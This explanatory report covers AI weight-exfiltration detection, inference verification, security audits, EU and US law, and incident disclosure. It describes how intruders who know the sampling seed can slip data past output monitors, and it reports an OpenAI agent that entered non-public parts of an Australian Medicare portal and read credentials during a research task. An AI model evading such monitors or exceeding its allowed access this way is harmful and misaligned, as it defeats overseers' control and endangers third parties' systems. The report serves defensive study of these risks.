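Rinberg and colleagues give two different false-positive rates for this result, below 1 percent in their abstract and 0.01 percent in their introduction. They present the measurements in a chart, with no table to show the exact rate. The rate is the share of honest tokens that the check labels dangerous. An honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5 percent chance of at least one false flag if the rate is 0.01 percent, and a 99 percent chance if it is 1 percent.

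Even the lower rate, 0.01 percent, is too high if a single flag sets off an alarm, because 250 answers of 200 tokens would contain five false flags on average. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested such an alarm on simulated streams of 250 answers. It went off for at least 98 percent of honest streams. It also missed every intruder who didn't know the seed, because those intruders' tokens were suspicious but never dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues had let operators decide how to combine flags, so this result is evidence against the alarm rule more than against the scoring.

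The newer method gathers evidence across answers. The evidence starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by some factor after each answer. Suppose that 10 percent of honest answers contain a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily. The factor might be 2.8 after such an answer and 0.8 after any other. For honest traffic, the average factor is then:

0.10 × 2.8 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 1

The evidence therefore does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200. If an intruder raised the share of such answers to 40 percent, the evidence would typically reach 200 after about 19 answers. The team allowed another one in 200 for errors in measuring the honest rate, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. If the prompts, model or software change, this limit no longer holds and the operator has to measure the honest rate again.

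In the simulations, this method caught every intruder who lacked the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It also raised no false alarms, but the simulations reused a small pool of answers, so this result is weaker evidence than months of real traffic would be.

Intruders who knew the seed could imitate honest variation. On one model, the method still caught all of them when they hid about 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest runs differ more, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, and with 1,000 GB of text a day, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take almost three years. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an intruder who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key.

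### What the check takes for granted

The checking server has to be trustworthy, since an intruder who controlled it could approve anything. It should be easier to protect than the inference server because it can run slow, simple code and have almost no outside connection. Independent teams could also run several checking servers.

The log must match the answers that actually left the data centre. Otherwise an intruder could send out one answer and record another. The intruder must also have no control over the seeds, because he could hide data in the choice of seed while every token looked normal. The method does not cover signals hidden in the timing of answers.

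Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases where a model's intended behaviour includes revealing its own weights. The trusted copy would produce the same text, so the checker would find nothing wrong. The checker would also miss a backdoor planted during training if the trusted copy had it.

Recomputation also needs the customer's prompt. An operator that promises zero retention would have to finish checking before deleting anything, or check only its own prompts.

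Customers can run the check themselves if the model is open, but with a closed model they don't have the weights, so they depend on the operator or an auditor. A hospital that rents an open model from a cloud company could ask it questions with random sampling switched off and recompute the answers on its own copy. Karvonen and colleagues did this in a small study of companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. The questions should look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest company that recognised them could run the right model only for the test.

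### Other methods and their costs

Token-DiFR, the seed-based scoring method of Karvonen and colleagues, can detect weights compressed to four bits within 300 tokens. Comparing the scores of two batches of that length, one from the declared model and one from the compressed version, would identify the compressed one more than 99.9 percent of the time. Smaller changes are harder to detect. When the team accepted output from two types of chip as legitimate, the extra variation partly hid a slight increase in the randomness setting on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

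| Method | Main cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests from outside | Many answers and a reference model | The answers resemble the declared model's on average |
| TOPLOC | Extra data with each answer, and recomputation | The declared model could have processed this text |
| Activation-DiFR | The same, with 25 to 75 percent less data | The same, with a better chance of noticing compression |
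| Token-DiFR | Recomputation with the seed | The model, settings and random choices match closely |
| Bit-exact recomputation | Detailed records and exact recomputation | The calculation matches completely |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Very slow computation by the operator | The calculation was correct, without revealing the weights |

Statistical tests require the least from the operator. One test compares a single answer to each prompt from the service with typically 100 from a reference copy of the declared model, and checks whether the service's answers rank among the reference answers as they would if both came from the same model. Such a test can reveal that a company has switched models for everyone, but it can't show that a particular answer came from the declared model.

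TOPLOC records some of the largest internal values that the model computes while processing a text, and a checker recomputes them. Karvonen and colleagues argue that TOPLOC misses small changes to the model, such as compression. They also note that a dishonest operator could write the text by other means, then run it through the declared model once to get a matching record to send. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, detects four-bit compression after two tokens but would not catch this deception either. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because their method is a rival to TOPLOC.

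A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret parts. It would suit customers of closed models best, because they could check an answer without having the weights or trusting the operator. But these proofs are slow to produce. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one system took 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prepare and 18 to prove. That estimate assumes a separate pass for every token. An operator might instead prove one pass over the finished answer, which could take far less time, but it would still take minutes, and users expect answers in seconds.

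### Matching every bit

Statistical scoring tolerates small differences, so an intruder can avoid detection by staying within that tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this tolerance is unnecessary. In tests on NVIDIA chips, the same calculation gave identical results under fixed conditions, except with some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

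To reproduce a calculation, the checker needs to know the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests normally changes during operation, and recording it takes one number per step. The checker also needs the seed and sampling settings to reproduce the choice of tokens. Any remaining difference then means something in the record is false.

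The checker doesn't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. Checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would give a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that falsified one record in 1,000. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the basic arithmetic for such a sample in a day, and that imitating the chips would take at least ten times as much work.

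The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most leading models. Cankaya got repeatable results from several of these models on real chips and expects adding them to be straightforward. The work also doesn't cover training.

Operators can instead use software whose results don't depend on how many requests run together. An early version reduced throughput by about 20 percent, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the version it built for its V4 models.

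### Use in practice

DeepSeek's software is in use, but it makes results repeatable rather than letting someone check them. There is little public evidence that verification itself is in use. Rinberg and colleagues thank a colleague for insights from "implementing the proposed scheme in real-world settings", but don't name the company or give the scale. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote that study, as well as the studies on Token-DiFR and on accumulating evidence. This suggests Anthropic is interested in the method, but doesn't show that the company checks Claude's answers this way. Karvonen and colleagues have released Token-DiFR as an add-on for vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, so smaller operators can try it without building their own.

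## Audits, disclosure and legal duties

Recomputing a model's answers can show which model produced them, but not whether someone has copied its weights or whether one employee can export them alone. A hospital that wants to know this before sending patients' records to an AI company usually can't inspect the data centre, so it has to rely on auditors, laws that punish false claims, and what the company chooses to disclose.

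### What the common certificates examine

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls. It can cover five categories, according to TechTarget: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the company decides whether to add the others. Most data centres choose only security and availability because their clients want to see those, according to Plante Moran's *SOC 2 for data center compliance* (2025). A hospital that uses a data centre could therefore receive a clean report from an auditor who never assessed the privacy category.

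A Type I report covers how the company designed its controls, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months. Auditors usually check samples. Suppose 1 percent of a year's approvals for access to the weights broke the company's rules. An auditor who checked 25 approvals would have only about a 22 percent chance of finding a violation.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To certify a company, an auditor checks whether it identifies its risks, chooses controls for them, and keeps reviewing both. The company decides how much risk to accept, so it could document a decision not to defend against foreign intelligence services and still earn the certificate.

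FedRAMP is the US government's approval scheme for cloud services that federal agencies use. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that FedRAMP requires controls from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue. An independent assessor checks the service against these controls, and a service needs more of them if a breach could do more harm. This makes FedRAMP more prescriptive than the other two schemes. But it covers only the service that agencies buy, so it may leave out the developer's research network, which may hold the checkpoints of its next model.

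Scope matters for all three. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to confirm that an assessment includes training environments, data pipelines and the systems that serve the model. The hospital can also ask whether these were included, because a genuine certificate may cover little more than the company's office software.

### Where the standards don't fit AI sites

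The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53, with the needs of a data centre where a single owner trains frontier models. Its February 2026 analysis found that many of the controls still apply, but that nobody had designed the standards for AI training. It identified six main gaps:

| Area | How an AI training site differs |
|---|---|
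| Network traffic | Most traffic runs between accelerators, beyond the reach of the usual barriers and inspection tools |
| Management systems | An intruder who controls them can affect a whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | Many parts carry their own firmware, and buyers have little influence over the few suppliers |
| Checkpoints | A file for restarting a training run is also a portable copy of the model |
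| Detection and response | Data move too fast for ordinary monitoring, and stopping work wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical security | Spies may exploit electrical emissions, which standards rarely cover outside classified sites |

An audit could mislead about the security of a model's checkpoints. If an auditor confirms that a company backs them up often and can restore them, the auditor would count this in the company's favour, even though each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

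The foundation recommends starting from SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and adding AI-specific ones, such as strict limits on access to checkpoint storage. It compared documents with a typical design, so its analysis can't show whether certified AI sites have fewer break-ins than others. The analysis also leaves out shared inference sites, where the hospital's prompts would probably go.

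A dedicated security standard would let companies show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 security experts. RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 standard now supply much of the content such a standard would need, but a customer such as a hospital still can't look up which companies meet them.

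### Security duties in the EU AI Act

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary, though a few governments had begun to turn some into law. The EU's AI Act has the broadest security duties of these laws.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

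Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Their providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate and fine providers.

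The Act doesn't define "adequate", so a voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter has to state which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include at least insiders, and outsiders who don't work for a state, which is roughly the group RAND's SL3 addresses. The company must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved.

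Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey Article 55, but must show in some other way that it does.

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers on 29 August how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and his date is probably more reliable because he represents providers in the EU. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler was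 still analysing the requests on 2 December, which suggests that the office had not yet taken a larger step.

A small evaluation staff and restricted complaint channels limit what the hospital gains from this. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The public complaints tool excludes Article 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company that builds its own product on the model can complain through a separate channel, and an engineer at the developer can report a problem anonymously, but a hospital that only uses a chatbot can do neither.

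### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They reserve most duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws:

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Highest penalty |
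|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

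Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law sets no minimum for those practices, so a company could comply by publishing and following a weak plan, but could face a penalty for falling short of an ambitious one. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, although the risk of a penalty also makes their promises more credible to customers.

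The duty to report incidents is narrow. In California, theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A thief could therefore copy a model and run it on his own servers without triggering a report. Illinois uses the same condition.

New York's legislature passed its law in 2025 but has since repealed and replaced the text, as the version published by the New York State Senate shows. National Law Review, apparently describing the earlier text, lists theft of weights and unauthorised access to them among the reportable incidents and does not mention injury. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new text as closer to California's law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers will report to a new office in the state's financial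 regulator within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the earlier New York bill for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. The group wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce minimum standards. An agency could raise these standards as attackers improved, whereas SB 53 mostly relies on each developer to update its own plan.

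The penalties may also be too small to matter. A company with annual revenue of 20 billion euros or dollars could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million per violation in California. The New York and Illinois laws can't be enforced until they take effect on 1 January 2027.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an independent auditor to check each year, from 1 January 2028, whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

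Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. But the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, not whether it meets a fixed level of security. Even with a clean report, the hospital would still have to read the framework to find out whether the company's measures are enough.

### The White House accord and NIST's drafts

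On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies promise four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

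The accord is mainly about how models behave. The companies promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four commitments mentions stolen weights or customers' prompts. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also specifies no common auditor or testing method. The hospital therefore couldn't compare one company's successful audit with another's. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop standards.

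The accord allows that governments might later turn its steps into law. Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from his announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

NIST's draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, explains in detail how to protect weights, data and management systems, but its advice will stay voluntary unless federal contracts adopt it. NIST is also preparing AI-specific additions to SP 800-53.

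*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concluded that a regime needs a capable institution, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The accord provides for outside verification but has few requirements and no enforcement. NIST's draft contains only voluntary requirements. California has enforcement but does not require an audit. Illinois will have enforcement and a required audit, but will not set a level of security. The EU formally has all four elements, but its security requirement is vague and its evaluation unit is small.

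The same researchers judged that standards set by law and enforced by a government agency would give the most security and place the heaviest burden on companies. They rated self-regulation lowest on both security and burden, with federal purchasing rules and industry certification in between. These ratings are informed judgements, since nobody has tried all four approaches on AI companies.

### The breach that OpenAI kept quiet

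OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to notify the authorities. IAPS reports that the company believed the attacker acted alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

That belief may have been correct, but outsiders could not test it. An intelligence agency might have recognised the attacker's methods from other cases, or warned other AI companies to look for them. A company also benefits from reaching a reassuring conclusion about its own breach, because it can then avoid bad publicity.

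Newer laws might not have changed the outcome. California's SB 53, for example, would probably not require a report if the same breach happened there now and injured nobody.

### The Australian portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave a model a research task about public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The model had trouble finding the figures, and on 18 June it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened medical records or data about individual patients.

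OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing past incidents after the Hugging Face breach. It emailed the Australian government at a publicly available address on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That was 84 days after the intrusion and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI discovered it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later in September.

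On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had approached technical counterparts instead of ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

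The portal's operator could have started its own investigation with as little as the date and the address of the affected site. Credentials the model had read may have remained usable during the delay. Wanting to get the facts right first is understandable, since a hasty notice can name the wrong system or cause needless alarm, but Kwon conceded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

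He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. In an ordinary data breach, the victim usually decides whether to tell others, but here the victim didn't know, and the company responsible had the best records. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents.

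OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately. It says it told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, which is encouraging but only one case. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. Outsiders can't check that claim, because they don't have the transcripts.

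The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI supports the idea. A 72-hour deadline starting on discovery would have brought the warning at least a week earlier. Deadlines that start on discovery could not have helped between 18 June and August, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the intrusion.

### What publication gives away

Disclosure helps attackers most when it describes a weakness that the company hasn't fixed. Exact monitoring limits are also sensitive. If a company announced that any transfer above 40 gigabytes triggers an alarm, a thief could keep each transfer below that size.

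Other facts are much less useful to an attacker. The hospital would learn a great deal from the statement "We defend against criminals and insiders, but not against foreign intelligence services", while an intelligence service would learn little, since it can spend months studying the site anyway. Even this statement has a drawback if only some companies publish one, because attackers can then pick the weakest company.

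If a company publishes no evidence about its security, a hospital can't tell whether the company's claims are true. Well-protected companies also lose, because they can't prove that their security spending achieved anything. IAPS argues that reporting incidents to governments could push companies to improve to protect their reputations. When reporting is voluntary, the same concern for reputation gives them a reason to hide incidents.

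SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But developers decide what to remove, and the law doesn't require an independent auditor to compare the two versions.

### Letting a few outsiders see more

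Several arrangements give some people the details without giving them to everyone.

| Arrangement | Who sees the details | What the hospital could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared auditors | A few people whom the government has vetted | Whether the site passed, and against which attackers |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who work inside the company for months | Whatever their contract lets them publish |
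| Incident sharing with governments | Officials, who can warn other companies | Totals, or nothing |
| Published summaries | Only the auditor and the company | Scope, methods and main failures |

Auditors with a government clearance could compare a site's defences with classified reports on what attackers can do. Mitch and colleagues also suggest giving developers access to the government's own penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. Finding qualified auditors may be the hardest part. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage even for Illinois's audits, which require no clearance, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes, which makes leaks less likely but makes the auditors' work harder to check later.

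Embedded evaluators can see how a company behaves when nobody has prepared for a visit. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why staff let the cyber test continue after an alert. METR's six days there in August came close to this arrangement, but OpenAI controlled which non-public details the report could include. Evaluators who spend months with the same colleagues may also become reluctant to criticise them. A contract that lets them report serious problems directly to a regulator would help with both difficulties.

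Incident sharing helps other companies more than it helps customers. IAPS wants it to include near misses, and suggests that governments could give declassified warnings in return. Agencies would have to guard the reports well, because an attacker could use a collection of them to learn which methods work. From January 2027 California will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Few developers are large enough to qualify, so removing names may not hide which company had an incident. If the summary listed one incident and only five companies could have reported it, customers would suspect all five.

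A published audit summary is the only one of these that the hospital can count on being able to read. It should name the sites and systems the auditor examined, the period covered, the attackers considered and any serious failures. It can do this without revealing passwords or alarm settings. If the summary states only that the company "substantially complied", the hospital could not tell whether a site can stop organised criminals or merely follows a modest security plan.
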